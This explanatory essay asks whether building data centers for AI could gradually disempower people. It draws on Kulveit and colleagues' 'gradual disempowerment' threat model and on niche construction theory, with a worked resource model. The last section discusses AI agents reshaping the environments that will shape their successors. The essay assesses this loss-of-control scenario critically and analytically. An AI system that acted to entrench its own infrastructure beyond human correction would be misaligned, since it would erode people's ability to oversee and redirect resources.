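# How building infrastructure for AI could gradually disempower people

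## The claim and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs in data centers, which are large buildings full of computers. Companies and governments are changing power grids, landscapes and laws to supply these buildings with electricity, cooling, water and land. One argument is that such changes could reinforce one another until human interests count for little in how societies use their resources. This could happen without any human or machine intending harm.

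Few published works make the whole argument. The outcome it warns of comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people might lose influence over society in small steps. The argument's account of how one step leads to the next borrows from niche construction, the process by which organisms change their surroundings and thereby the selection pressures on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* briefly mentions computing infrastructure and competition for land and energy, but it does not discuss where data centers go or use niche construction, so the link between the two bodies of work is an inference.

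### What a data center consists of

Wiseman (2026), in an introduction for policymakers, describes data centers as warehouses full of computer servers. Operators stack the servers in racks, line the racks up in rows, and connect them with switches and routers. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Energy demand from AI* that servers use around 60 percent of a modern data center's electricity, data storage about 5 percent, and networking up to 5 percent.

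Data centers that train and run AI differ from older ones mainly in how much power they use in a small space. An ordinary rack commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips stands a little over two meters tall, holds 72 processors and draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from a research group that tracks AI computing. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which fans cannot remove fast enough. Liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips carries the heat to water, which takes it out of the room. Outside, some sites evaporate water from the local supply in a cooling tower. Others blow air over refrigeration coils, which uses less water but more electricity from the grid.

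Estimates of the share of a data center's electricity used for cooling vary. The IEA gives about 7 percent for the most efficient large sites and over 30 percent for less efficient company-owned ones. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives a typical figure of 40 percent.

A data center's electricity arrives over a grid connection and passes through transformers to the equipment. Batteries cover the first moments of an outage, and diesel generators take over if it lasts. The generators rarely run, but operators install many of them. Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* (2026) reports almost 40 attached to a single building in Virginia.

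Lawson and colleagues report that most developers prefer to buy power from the local utility. Some sign a contract with a particular power plant that feeds the grid, and some build their own plant on or beside the site. A developer must apply for a grid connection, and the utility checks whether the system could still meet demand in the few hours of the year when demand is highest. If it could not, the developer waits for new lines or power plants, which typically take several years longer to build than the data center.

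A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and measures power, the rate at which a site uses electricity. A megawatt-hour (MWh) measures energy, the amount used over time, and equals one megawatt drawn for one hour. The average US household uses about 10.5 MWh a year, according to *Energy use in homes*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), so one megawatt-hour would last it about five weeks. A 100 MW data center running at full power uses one megawatt-hour in 36 seconds.

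One hundred megawatts is also roughly where industry analysts start to call a data center "hyperscale", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). Many sites are now far larger. In April 2026 developers announced the Stratos Project in rural Utah, with a projected capacity of 9,000 MW, or 9 gigawatts. That is twice the electricity the whole state now uses, according to Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*. Figures like this one describe capacity, and Epoch AI finds that AI data centers on average draw only 60 to 80 percent of theirs. Some figures also cover only the computers, leaving out the further 20 to 50 percent used for cooling and other overhead.

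### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step, effectively irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover. By the end, people would be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (Kulveit et al.).

The paper begins with the question of why large institutions serve people at all, to the extent that they do. Part of the answer is explicit control: people vote, and they buy one product rather than another. They can also strike or boycott. Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to what can be called implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's labor, taxes and cooperation. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to run schools and extend rights, whatever its leaders think of voters. Even a dictatorship needs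 people to staff its police. ("Alignment" here means only the degree to which a system gives people what they want, and nobody in this debate supposes that the degree was ever perfect.)

Implicit alignment is hard to notice because it has almost never been absent. The closest thing to a test case is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on oil revenue or similar income and so depends less on its taxpayers. Such a government can ignore its citizens more easily, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to push ordinary states in the same direction once taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages. Their prediction assumes that AI takes over human work. Data centers could reshape a region's power grid and laws well before AI displaces many workers there, so the argument about infrastructure has to explain separately how building them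 could disempower people.

Disempowerment could take a milder, relative form or a harsher, absolute one. Under relative disempowerment, people stay well supplied and may even grow richer, but their share of influence over the economy and its resources shrinks. Output rises, but a growing share goes to purposes that no person chose; the paper gives building computing infrastructure as one example. Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer reliably secure even basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same distinction to culture and to the state, where the relative form would leave elections in place but move real decisions out of voters' reach. Rising living standards would therefore be good evidence against a claim of absolute disempowerment, but almost none against a claim of relative disempowerment.

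Some researchers use "disempowerment" for something smaller. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) is about disempowerment among individual users of AI chatbots, which it distinguishes from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### The five premises

In the argument about data centers, "machine needs" means the physical and legal conditions that AI hardware requires to run and expand. The phrase does not imply that machines want anything.

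1. Demand for computing changes land, grids, water systems and rules in ways that outlast any one project.
2. What suits the machines sometimes leaves people worse supplied.
3. Institutions adapt to machine needs faster than people can correct them.
4. The changed surroundings make further growth easier.
5. Continued long enough, this removes people's ability to command resources or reverse course.

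The conclusion is that people could lose control of their surroundings even if no one intends to harm them. None of the five premises includes a motive. A utility can build a power line because a customer will pay for it, and a county can rezone farmland because it wants the tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues reach the same conclusion about AI in general, arguing that individuals and institutions following their local incentives are enough to cause this loss of control.

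The first three premises don't establish disempowerment on their own, since they could also be true of railways or steelmaking, which reshaped land and law but left people in charge. Premise 4 adds a feedback loop, a chain of effects that strengthens the change that started it, and premise 5 adds the disaster. Someone who accepts the first four premises but rejects the fifth has a serious complaint about planning and electricity bills, but isn't claiming that humanity is losing control.

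Lasting changes would support premise 1, such as a transmission line that remains after its first customer has left, or a rule that officials wrote for one wave of projects and then applied to the next. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate power markets in the United States, has approved fast-track procedures that let several grid operators study selected power plants out of turn. Lawson and colleagues link these procedures to concern that demand, largely from data centers, will outgrow supply. If the procedures outlast the current rush, they would support the premise. Changes that disappear with the project would count against it, and so would changes that utilities were going to make anyway. The second possibility is plausible, because researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whom Lawson and colleagues cite, found that recent grid investment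 mostly went to aging equipment and resilience. Cancelled projects could count either way. A project that was only announced leaves little behind, but a transmission line that the utility had already built would remain after the project was cancelled.

Premise 2 includes the word "sometimes", so one well-documented case would be enough to establish it. It is more useful to know how often people end up worse supplied, and by how much. The evidence should show rivalry, in which one user's consumption of a resource leaves less of it, or a higher price, for others. A rise in household bills would support the premise if it remained after researchers had accounted for fuel prices, storms and other things that affect bills. Falling bills near new data centers would be evidence against it, and could plausibly occur because a large, steady customer spreads the fixed cost of the grid over more sales.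 In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA treats both results as possible, depending on how much spare supply a system has and how regulators divide the costs. A national average could hide either result, so researchers need evidence from individual places.

Premise 3 compares how fast institutions adapt to machine needs with how fast people can respond, so evidence about only one of these speeds proves little. Cases where officials grant an exemption in months and residents then need years to overturn it would support the premise. Refusals and repeals that arrive in time would weaken it, as would a moratorium, which is a temporary legal ban on approving or building new data centers. Evidence that a planning office keeps developers waiting as long as objectors would also weaken it, because that office is not adapting to machine needs faster than people can respond.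 The long waits for grid connections suggest that some institutions are in roughly that position. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a related objection to Kulveit and colleagues, arguing that their scenario shows a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although the history of technology gives every reason to expect conflict and changes of course.

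Clusters of data centers don't by themselves support premise 4, since they can form simply because a place was suitable to begin with. The densest cluster in the world is in Northern Virginia, where The Avery Review counts 277 active sites within 20 miles of Loudoun and another 122 under construction. The same article traces this cluster to the area's closeness to Washington and to infrastructure that dates from postwar urban renewal. To support the premise, researchers would have to show that something the earlier data centers left behind, such as a substation or a favorable zoning code, made the later ones quicker or cheaper to build. The opposite finding would be that earlier data centers made later ones harder to build, through longer queues for power or more opposition from neighbors. Lawson and colleagues note that developers already expect to build more in new regions, often rural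 ones, because the wait for power in the established ones has grown too long. This is the kind of negative feedback that Jedlička finds missing from gradual scenarios. It would be strong evidence against the premise only if it slowed the growth of data centers as a whole, rather than just moving that growth elsewhere.

Premise 5 is about a future state, so any evidence for it now has to be indirect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people lose meaningful influence, and they permanently lack any realistic way to restore it. Dependence on infrastructure does not meet these conditions by itself, and neither does complexity, since people can keep meaningful control of infrastructure without understanding every component. If a community closed or shrank a large data center it had come to depend on, that would be evidence against the premise.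 Repeated cases in which people tried to use their legal power to change course and nothing happened would be evidence for it. Lock-in is an intermediate case, in which past investment and rules make a course hard to leave even when a better one exists. It is unclear how hard leaving must become before it is no longer a realistic option, and much of the disagreement over premise 5 is about this question.

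Gradual disempowerment is also hard to measure. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labor's and AI's shares of national income, and the amount of money that AI systems spend without supervision. They have no measure for infrastructure. An obvious candidate would be the share of a region's power and land that its residents could still redirect. Kulveit and colleagues also list as an open question the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which takes up the problem for military systems, calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and warns that people might not detect the loss of control until they had already ceded their authority.

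## Niche construction in evolutionary biology

The fourth premise describes a loop in which changed surroundings make further growth easier. Biologists have studied such loops in animals and plants since the 1980s. They have worked out fairly exact conditions for when one exists, but still disagree about whether the idea adds anything to evolutionary theory.

The Harvard biologist Richard Lewontin objected to the usual account of adaptation, in which the environment poses problems and the organisms best equipped to solve them leave the most offspring. He argued that organisms help create those problems, because they construct their conditions of life from "bits and pieces" of the external environment (1983, quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). The Oxford biologist John Odling-Smee coined the term "niche construction" later in the 1980s and, according to *An introduction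 to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016), was the first to argue that biologists should recognize it as an evolutionary process. He then developed the idea with Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman in a short article (1996) and a book (2003), both titled *Niche Construction*.

Niche construction is the process by which organisms, through their metabolism, activities and choices, modify their own or each other's niches. A niche here is the sum of all the natural selection pressures on a population. Digging a hole is therefore niche construction only if the hole affects which organisms survive and breed. Migration also counts, because it exposes the animal to new selection pressures.

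Laland and colleagues give two criteria for niche construction. An organism must significantly modify environmental conditions, and the modification must influence selection on that organism or another. To show that evolution has followed, a researcher must also find a population that changed in response. Researchers have to judge what counts as "significantly", because everything an organism does alters its surroundings a little.

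Evidence that species evolve in response to niche construction is patchier than the long lists of examples suggest. Laland and colleagues acknowledge that, for many nests and burrows, nobody has yet shown that the building influenced the evolution of the builder or of any other species. Some of the clearer cases come from microbes. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers grew mutant bacteria alongside their ancestral strain and sampled the mixtures roughly every hour for ten hours. How well each mutant did depended on which strain was in the majority, and the advantage shifted within hours, which suggests that the strains were altering their shared environment in different ways.

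Some constructed surroundings last long enough for later generations to inherit them, which biologists call ecological inheritance. Spiders inherit genes for building webs, and each generation builds its own. Webs can still shape the evolution of spiders, since every generation lives with them, but *Niche Construction* doesn't count them as ecological inheritance because no web passes from parent to offspring. A cuckoo, by contrast, chooses the nest in which its chick will hatch, so it passes on selection pressures as well as genes.

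### The beaver and the earthworm

A beaver dam is an example of niche construction and of two related ideas, one of which is ecosystem engineering. *Positive and negative effects of organisms as physical ecosystem engineers* (Jones, Lawton and Shachak, 1997) defines ecosystem engineers as organisms that control the availability of resources to other organisms by causing physical changes in materials. A beaver qualifies if its pond gives other species somewhere to live, whether or not anything evolves as a result. Advocates of niche construction theory accept this distinction. On their website's *Related concepts* page, they write that evidence of ecosystem engineering is not evidence of niche construction, although engineers whose effects persist are excellent candidates for it.

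The other is the extended phenotype, Richard Dawkins's term for an adaptation that appears outside the body of the organism whose genes produce it. On this view, a dam is an adaptation just as a beaver's teeth are. Genes for building good dams spread because dams help the beavers that carry those genes. Dawkins's analysis considers how a dam affects the spread of dam-building genes. Niche construction theory also considers its effects on other beaver genes, because life in a pond changes selection on traits from social behavior to vulnerability to disease. These selection pressures last as long as the dam and the pond do, often after the builders have died.

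The extended phenotype covers only adaptations with a genetic basis, whereas niche construction also includes learned behavior and accidental side effects. For example, snails in the Negev desert eat lichens that grow inside rocks, which produces soil that supports the local ecosystem. The soil is a side effect of the snails' feeding rather than an adaptation, but it could still change selection on whatever lives there.

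Earthworms are the standard example of niche construction whose effects accumulate slowly. Over many generations, they change the structure and chemistry of the soil by burrowing, dragging leaves underground and leaving casts. *Niche Construction* analyzes the case with two genetic loci, or positions on the genome. One influences how a worm processes soil, and the other influences a trait that soil conditions select on, such as skin structure or mucus secretion. When a soil-processing gene spreads, selection on the skin gene barely changes at first because the soil has hardly changed. Over many generations, the soil changes and so does selection on the skin gene. If worms then stopped processing soil, the altered soil would keep favoring the same kind of skin for some time.

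Similarly, Kwa-speaking farmers in West Africa cleared rainforest to grow yams, which left more standing water, where malaria-carrying mosquitoes breed. More malaria meant stronger selection for the sickle-cell gene, because one copy of it protects against the disease. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2001), in *Cultural niche construction and human evolution*, point out that the number of yam farmers would predict the gene's frequency poorly. The frequency probably depends on the amount of standing water, which is also affected by rainfall.

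### The resource model

Their mathematical model has a variable for this intermediate quantity. The first version, in *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction* (1996), linked constructors directly to the resource they produce. *Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology* (1999) added processes that renew or deplete the resource independently, as rain does with standing water. The 2001 paper applied the same equation to learned behavior:

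Rₜ = λ₁Rₜ₋₁(1 − γxₜ) + λ₂xₜ + λ₃

- R is the amount of the resource, on a scale from 0 to 1, and t is the generation.
- x is the share of the population that constructs.
- λ₁ is the fraction of the previous generation's resource that survives natural decay. If it is 1, nothing decays.
- λ₂ is how much the resource would gain in one generation if everyone constructed.
- λ₃ is how much renews independently of the population.
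- γ is the strength of depletion by constructors.

The λs add up to at most 1, which keeps R on its scale. The model also assumes that constructors either add to the resource or deplete it, so λ₂ or γ is always zero.

The resource in turn affects selection on a gene with two versions, or alleles, A and a. Each individual's fitness is a fixed amount plus an amount that depends on R. The second amount is εR for AA, ε(1 − R) for aa, and ε√(R(1 − R)) for Aa, where ε is the strength of the effect. When ε is positive, A does better if the resource is common and a does better if it is scarce. For example, with ε at 0.3 and a fixed fitness of 1 for everyone, a resource level of 0.2 gives AA a fitness of 1.06 and aa a fitness of 1.24. At a level of 0.8, AA has 1.24 and aa has 1.06. The direction of selection switches at 0.5, where all three genotypes are equally fit.

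The run below uses one of the paper's sets of values: λ₁ = 0.5, λ₂ = 0.4, λ₃ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. The shares of constructors, which are invented for illustration, rise steadily for five generations, and then everyone stops constructing. Mating is random, and A starts as half of all copies of the gene.

| Generation | Constructors (x) | Left from before | Added by constructors | Independent renewal | Resource (R) | Frequency of A after selection |
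|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | – | – | – | 0.20 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 48.6% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 47.9% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 48.2% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 49.4% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 51.7% |
| 6 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 51.8% |
| 7 | 0 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 50.9% |

Generation 2 shows the time lag. If the share of constructors, x, stays constant, the resource R settles at (λ₃ + λ₂x)/(1 − λ₁). For x = 0.4 this is 0.52, which is enough to favor A. But earlier generations left so little of the resource that R is still only 0.40, and A keeps declining. Generation 6 shows the momentum. Nobody constructs any more, but enough of the resource remains for A to gain slightly. Selection turns against A only in generation 7.

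The length of both delays depends mostly on how durable the resource is. Suppose that 90 percent of it survives each generation, that a fully constructing population adds 0.09, and that 0.01 renews independently. With no constructors, the resource settles at 0.1. If everyone then starts constructing, R doesn't pass 0.5 until the sixth generation. If everyone stops after R has reached its maximum, it stays above 0.5 for another seven generations. With the less durable resource in the table, both delays are about one generation. Laland and colleagues found that during a long lag, A might fall below one copy in ten million before selection began to favor it, and in a small population it could disappear first.

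Constructed surroundings can also make a harmful allele spread. Suppose outside conditions favor A, giving AA a fixed fitness of 1.1, Aa 1.0 and aa 0.9, values that the 2001 paper also uses. If the population keeps the resource down at 0.1, total fitness becomes 1.13 for AA, 1.09 for Aa and 1.17 for aa, so the genotype that outside conditions favor least is now the fittest. The outcome depends on the population's history, because the a allele takes over only if it already makes up more than a third of all copies of the gene. Below that share, most of its carriers are Aa, the least fit genotype, so it dies out.

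The constructing trait can spread even when it puts those who have it at a disadvantage. One way is hitchhiking, where construction creates conditions that favor another gene, and the constructing trait spreads with that gene because the two tend to occur in the same individuals. Another is social learning. In one of the 2001 paper's examples, people with one version of a learned trait have a fitness of 1.1 and people with the other have 0.9. If three quarters of the children of mixed couples adopt the lower-fitness version, it can still displace the other entirely.

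Han and Hui (2014) reused the resource equation in *Niche Construction on Environmental Gradients*, running it on a simulated grid of 200 by 200 cells in which independent renewal rose smoothly from bottom to top. The genotypes nonetheless formed bands with sharp edges. These bands appeared even without niche construction, but stronger construction moved them into poorer areas. They also note that a species can persist in places it could no longer invade, because its existing population maintains the conditions it needs.

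These results show what could happen given the assumed fitness formulas. Manning and Godfray (2004), in *Niche Markets*, a review of the 2003 book, found the range of behavior potentially interesting but complained that there were few broad conclusions.

### When construction does harm

Niche construction, by definition, need not be beneficial. In the model, negative niche construction means depleting a valuable resource. With λ₁ = 0.9, λ₃ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, again values from the 2001 paper, an untouched resource stays at its maximum of 1. If everyone begins depleting it, it falls to 0.55 in one generation and 0.35 in two, then settles at 0.18. If only a fifth of the population depletes it, it eventually falls to about 0.53.

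Organisms that change their environment can harm other species. Parasites competing inside one host extract resources so fast that they kill it sooner. Some plants release chemicals that alter the surroundings of neighboring species. Pine and chaparral trees accumulate oils and litter that help forest fires spread, and they have evolved resistance to fire. Some of the pines now need fire for their seeds to germinate, as *Niche Construction* notes, so they depend on a hazard they help create.

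Niche construction can also harm the constructors, often after a delay. A practice that helps now may be damaging after several generations, because its effects accumulate. According to *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* (2017), R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, apparently assumed that growing populations would degrade their environments. But *Negative niche construction favors the evolution of cooperation* describes a computer model in which populations that harmed their own environments kept creating new opportunities to adapt, which helped cooperative individuals survive.

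Gluckman, Low and Hanson (2020), in *Anthropocene-related disease*, apply the idea of harmful construction to human health. They reserve "niche construction" for species such as beavers and termites, which protect themselves from environmental variation by building in much the same way over many generations. They argue that people are instead "niche modifiers", who keep changing their surroundings without reaching an equilibrium. Because people make these changes for comfort, prosperity and stimulation as well as survival, the results may not suit human biology. Changes in how people produce, preserve and transport food made it easy to overeat, which contributes to obesity, diabetes and heart disease. Heavy use of antibiotics selected for resistant bacteria.

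People usually respond to such problems with another innovation, such as a new antibiotic or an appetite-suppressing drug, which may cause new problems. Going back is seldom acceptable, because people rely on the technology by the time its harm becomes clear. Those who suffer most are also often far from those who cause the change. Gluckman and colleagues make a reasonable case for this pattern, but they don't measure how much disease it explains. Their evidence is weakest for digital technology, because much of it consists of associations between use and poor mental health.

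Their article also measures harm differently from the population models, where harm means leaving fewer descendants. Obesity or anxiety can make life worse without reducing how many descendants people leave. The argument about data centers is also about how well people live and how much influence they have, so showing that a change did not affect human reproduction would not rebut it.

### Is it an evolutionary process?

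Everyone in the dispute agrees that organisms alter their environments. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in *On Niche Construction and Extended Evolutionary Theory*, calls this obvious to "even the most casual observer". The 2003 book provoked disagreement because it described niche construction as a second major participant in evolution, after natural selection, and called for evolutionary theory to be reformulated.

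*The Niche Construction Perspective* (2014) sets out the disagreement between Laland, who argued for the theory, and his four co-authors, including Scott-Phillips, who argued for the skeptics. The skeptics define evolution as change in the frequency of genes, produced by four processes: natural selection, random drift, mutation and migration. Niche construction can start these processes, but so can a change in the climate, which nobody calls an evolutionary process. The skeptics therefore think that treating niche construction as equivalent to selection confuses a cause of evolution with evolution itself.

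Laland replies that niche construction differs from a change in the climate because it isn't random. Organisms act on genetic or learned information and push their surroundings in particular directions over many generations. He would therefore count anything that systematically biases selection as an evolutionary process. The dispute is partly about terminology, but it is also about whether construction tends to make surroundings suit the constructor. Laland expects that on average it does in the short term, because an animal whose effects on its surroundings were random would not survive. The skeptics see no reason to expect a tendency either way. They point out that no process filters out harmful construction the way selection filters out harmful genes. Both sides think evidence could in principle settle the factual question, though they disagree about how easily.

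They also disagree about what the theory has achieved, and the main example is the ability of some adults to digest milk. The genes for it are common in populations with a history of dairy farming. Researchers sympathetic to niche construction helped to establish that dairying came first and the genes spread afterward, whereas biologists working in the standard tradition had long supposed the reverse. Laland thinks this shows that a framework can direct attention to the right question. The skeptics answer that standard theory explains this order equally well, because farming changed the diet and selection then favored the genes. A successful prediction that standard theory could not accommodate would persuade them, but they don't believe anyone has made one.

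Critics also say the definition is too broad. If niche construction includes everything organisms do to the world, they argue, biologists can hardly have neglected it. They have studied coevolution, sexual selection and social behavior for decades, and all of these involve organisms changing the conditions of selection. In a review quoted in *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process*, Edmund Brodie accuses the 2003 book of attacking a "straw man". Manning and Godfray give the example of plant succession, in which early plants change a site in ways that let others replace them. Ecologists had a theory of this nearly a century before the book appeared. Laland replies that researchers studied such processes piecemeal and paid too little attention to indirect effects that pass through soil, water and other physical resources.

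The skeptics are more convincing on the most ambitious claims, since even Laland agrees that standard theory can in principle handle every case. His more modest claim, that the framework leads researchers to look for delayed and indirect effects they would otherwise miss, is harder to dismiss. Models of ecological inheritance are some evidence for it.

### What carries over outside biology

Both sides of this dispute accept that organisms alter their surroundings, that the alterations can outlast whoever made them, and that they can change what succeeds afterward. An argument about infrastructure relies only on these points and makes no claim about how genes change, so it doesn't depend on how the dispute is resolved. Nor does it require that anyone intended the effects. Dairy farming, which is learned rather than genetically inherited, changed the human genome without farmers meaning it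 to.

Natural selection is harder to transfer to infrastructure because power lines and zoning codes don't reproduce. Anyone who borrows the idea must specify what takes the place of survival and reproduction. In the 2001 model, a learned practice spreads by teaching and imitation, but the evolutionary response is still genetic. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) goes further, with a proof of concept in which units that don't reproduce still alter the selection pressures acting on them. For infrastructure, the nearest substitute is probably how well different projects secure money, power and permission, and how often other developers then copy them. The constructor is also harder to identify than it is with beavers, since people, companies and AI systems are all candidates.

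The distinction between engineering and niche construction is still useful after this substitution because it matches the difference between premises 1 and 4. A lasting change to the surroundings is engineering, and it becomes niche construction only if it affects what gets built next.

The resource equation can be used to track anything that accumulates and decays, if someone measures the coefficients again for each new case. The switch at 0.5 comes from the fitness formulas Laland and colleagues chose, so it does not carry over. The relation between durability and delay is more general. Where surroundings last for decades, the effects of building may be hard to see at first and may continue long after the building stops.

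Biology has no general rule about who benefits from niche construction. The skeptics' objection that construction can raise or lower fitness applies at least as strongly to power grids and laws. Calling the growth of data centers niche construction therefore does not establish whether people gain or lose by it.

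## Who is doing the building: people, companies or AI systems

A beaver that builds a dam also lives in the pond, and its offspring inherit both the pond and its genes. With a data center, these roles are divided. A company pays for the building, AI models run inside it, and the people nearby live with the new power lines. The argument's claim depends on which of them counts as the constructor. If people are the constructors, some of them may be building surroundings that suit others badly. If AI systems are the constructors, they are shaping the conditions in which their successors will run.

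Nobody appears to have published a study that applies niche construction directly to the electricity, water or land that data centers use. The closest work is *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026), which applies the biological idea to AI agents, mostly in software. *From "Tool" to "Niche Partner"* is also related, but it calls AI an "environment engineer" only as a metaphor, and ties AI's influence to the companies and states that deploy it.

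The table sets out three readings. The entries for companies are inferences, since no source spells them out for data centers.

| Constructor | Variation | Inheritance | Selection | Does it meet the biological definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Technologies, laws, ways of living | Buildings, institutions, knowledge | Which practices people keep and copy; sometimes which genes spread | Yes for dairy farming; nobody has shown it for data centers |
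| Companies together with their AI | Sites, designs, business strategies | Capital, contracts, grid connections | Which projects win money, power and permission | Only if selection can work without reproduction |
| AI systems | Model weights, code, training methods | Copied weights and code, altered tools | Which models people fund, run and develop further | Nearly, for software; no, for land and power |

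### People as constructors

The first and conventional reading is that people do the building. *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* describes humans as "perhaps the ultimate niche constructors" and attributes most of what they build to accumulated culture. What people build sometimes affects human genes too. Laland and colleagues give the example of starchy crops, which favored people with extra copies of a gene for the starch-digesting enzyme in saliva.

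Data centers are too recent to have had a comparable effect on human genes. They could easily change selection on other species, for instance if a builder drained a wetland where frogs bred. That would meet the biological definition but have no bearing on whether people are losing influence. For this reading to be useful here, the surroundings must act on something other than genes. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) suggests culture as one candidate. For example, a technical standard, once locked in, affects which later technologies succeed.

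*Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* redefines a niche as the "stably entrenched pattern" in which a person or group relates to and interacts with their environment. It defines a technological niche disruption as a process, brought about through technology, that interrupts or overturns that pattern.

Such disruptions occur on four scales. Fire changed human diets and bodies over evolutionary time. On the scale of societies, the mechanical ventilator kept hearts beating in patients with no brain activity, and societies responded with a new concept, brain death. A chatbot that imitates a dead relative may disrupt grieving within a single life. A phone notification can disrupt concentration for a moment. Data centers mostly belong on the second scale, where groups adapt by changing their institutions and habits.

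People whose niche has been disrupted can alter their surroundings again, move away, or adapt. For example, a household whose well ran low after a data center opened could drill deeper, sell the house, or use less water. Drilling and moving cost money, so the same change harms poor households more. A change to a regional grid also affects every household on it, while a change in one household rarely affects the grid.

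The definition requires more than a slight change in habits, so a somewhat higher electricity bill would not count as a disruption, but a farm family having to give up farming would. Many of the losses that premise 2 covers are probably too small to count. Disruption is also not always bad, since it can free people from a niche that was harming them.

This account shows clearly who has to adapt, but it applies equally well to firearms or the printing press, so it gives no special reason to worry about AI. It also suggests that "people" is too broad an answer to the question of who is building, because the technologies that disrupt someone's niche usually come from other people's niche construction. Harvard Design Magazine describes technology companies determined to build and nearby communities equally determined to resist, and it would be odd to treat the two as one builder.

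### Companies and their AI systems as one unit

The second reading treats a company and the AI it runs as a single builder. Baciak and colleagues call the leading AI laboratories the "organisms" in their evolutionary account. These laboratories compete for capital, computing power, talent and data, and put pressure on one another through benchmarks and market position. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes how companies turn investment into data centers, and how access to data centers then determines who can develop advanced AI and on what terms. If the resulting models earn enough to pay for the next data center, the company has built surroundings that favor its own growth.

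Since companies and data centers have no offspring, this reading depends on the kind of selection that *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* simulates. In the simulation, small environments randomly produce units of two types. The units have no parents, but each leaves a trace in its surroundings that raises the chance of more units of the same type appearing there. At regular intervals the program removes every unit, so only the traces carry over. The type that leaves the stronger trace can still spread, even against a type whose units last longer. "Memory", meaning stability over time in the mix of types, replaces heredity.

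The paper is about the origin of life, but the arrangement it simulates resembles the one around data centers. Investors, utilities and counties keep producing data centers, and earlier projects leave traces that could make later ones more likely. In the simulation, a trace favors the type that left it. A tax exemption written for data centers works the same way, while a substation that could serve a steel mill equally well favors any large user of power. The simulation adds no new types, so it can show which existing kind of project spreads but not where new kinds come from.

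It is less clear that a company and its AI form a single unit of selection. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes changes in how information is stored and passed on from the emergence of a new, higher-level unit of selection. AI has plausibly changed how information is stored and passed on. But a company and its models would form a new unit only if they succeeded or failed together, and they do so only in part. A company can retire a model and carry on, and if it has published the model's weights, others can keep running the model after the company closes.

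In *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre*, Korecki and Carissimo (2026) propose a different unit of analysis, the data center itself. Its walls separate inside from outside, as a membrane does. Its cooling system holds temperature between 18 and 27°C and humidity between 40 and 60 percent. Technicians replace worn parts much as a body replaces cells, and the building competes with plants, animals and people for space, water and energy. Korecki and Carissimo conclude that one may well treat it as a form of artificial life.

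Most of these similarities would also hold for a refrigerated warehouse, so they are weak evidence. The differences that Korecki and Carissimo identify are more informative. A data center cannot reproduce without people. An animal's nervous system works to keep the animal alive, whereas a data center's computations sustain it only as long as the market pays for them. Programs can also run in any data center, unlike an animal's mind, which is tied to its kind of body.

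That last difference matters for niche construction because a beaver benefits from the particular pond it made, whereas a model isn't tied to one site and its operator can move it to another. The company connects the model to the site, since it controls the first and owns or rents the second. On this second reading, the company is therefore the best candidate, with its models and buildings as things it uses, though calling it an organism adds little.

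### AI systems as constructors

Baciak and colleagues make the most direct case for the third reading. They argue that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) have begun to modify the environments in which people will judge them and their successors. They give three examples from early 2026. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, changes codebases in ways that create new possibilities for its later work. Agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, pass skills to robots, which then make new abilities available to the agents. In the programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project, which trains a small language model from scratch, AI agents contributed 110 code optimizations in 12 hours without human help. Such optimizations alter the training systems that will produce later models.

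The agents in these examples clearly change their environment, but there is little evidence that these changes alter selection. Baciak and colleagues report that Claude Code chains about 21 tool calls per task, and that its longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Those figures measure how much the agent does on its own, not whether a codebase it has reshaped favors Claude Code over a rival. To test that, a researcher could check whether an agent does better than its competitors on code it has maintained for a long time, and whether programmers keep using it for that reason. Baciak and colleagues do not claim that AI systems redesign themselves in a closed loop. They also identify the constructors as agents in one passage and laboratories in the next.

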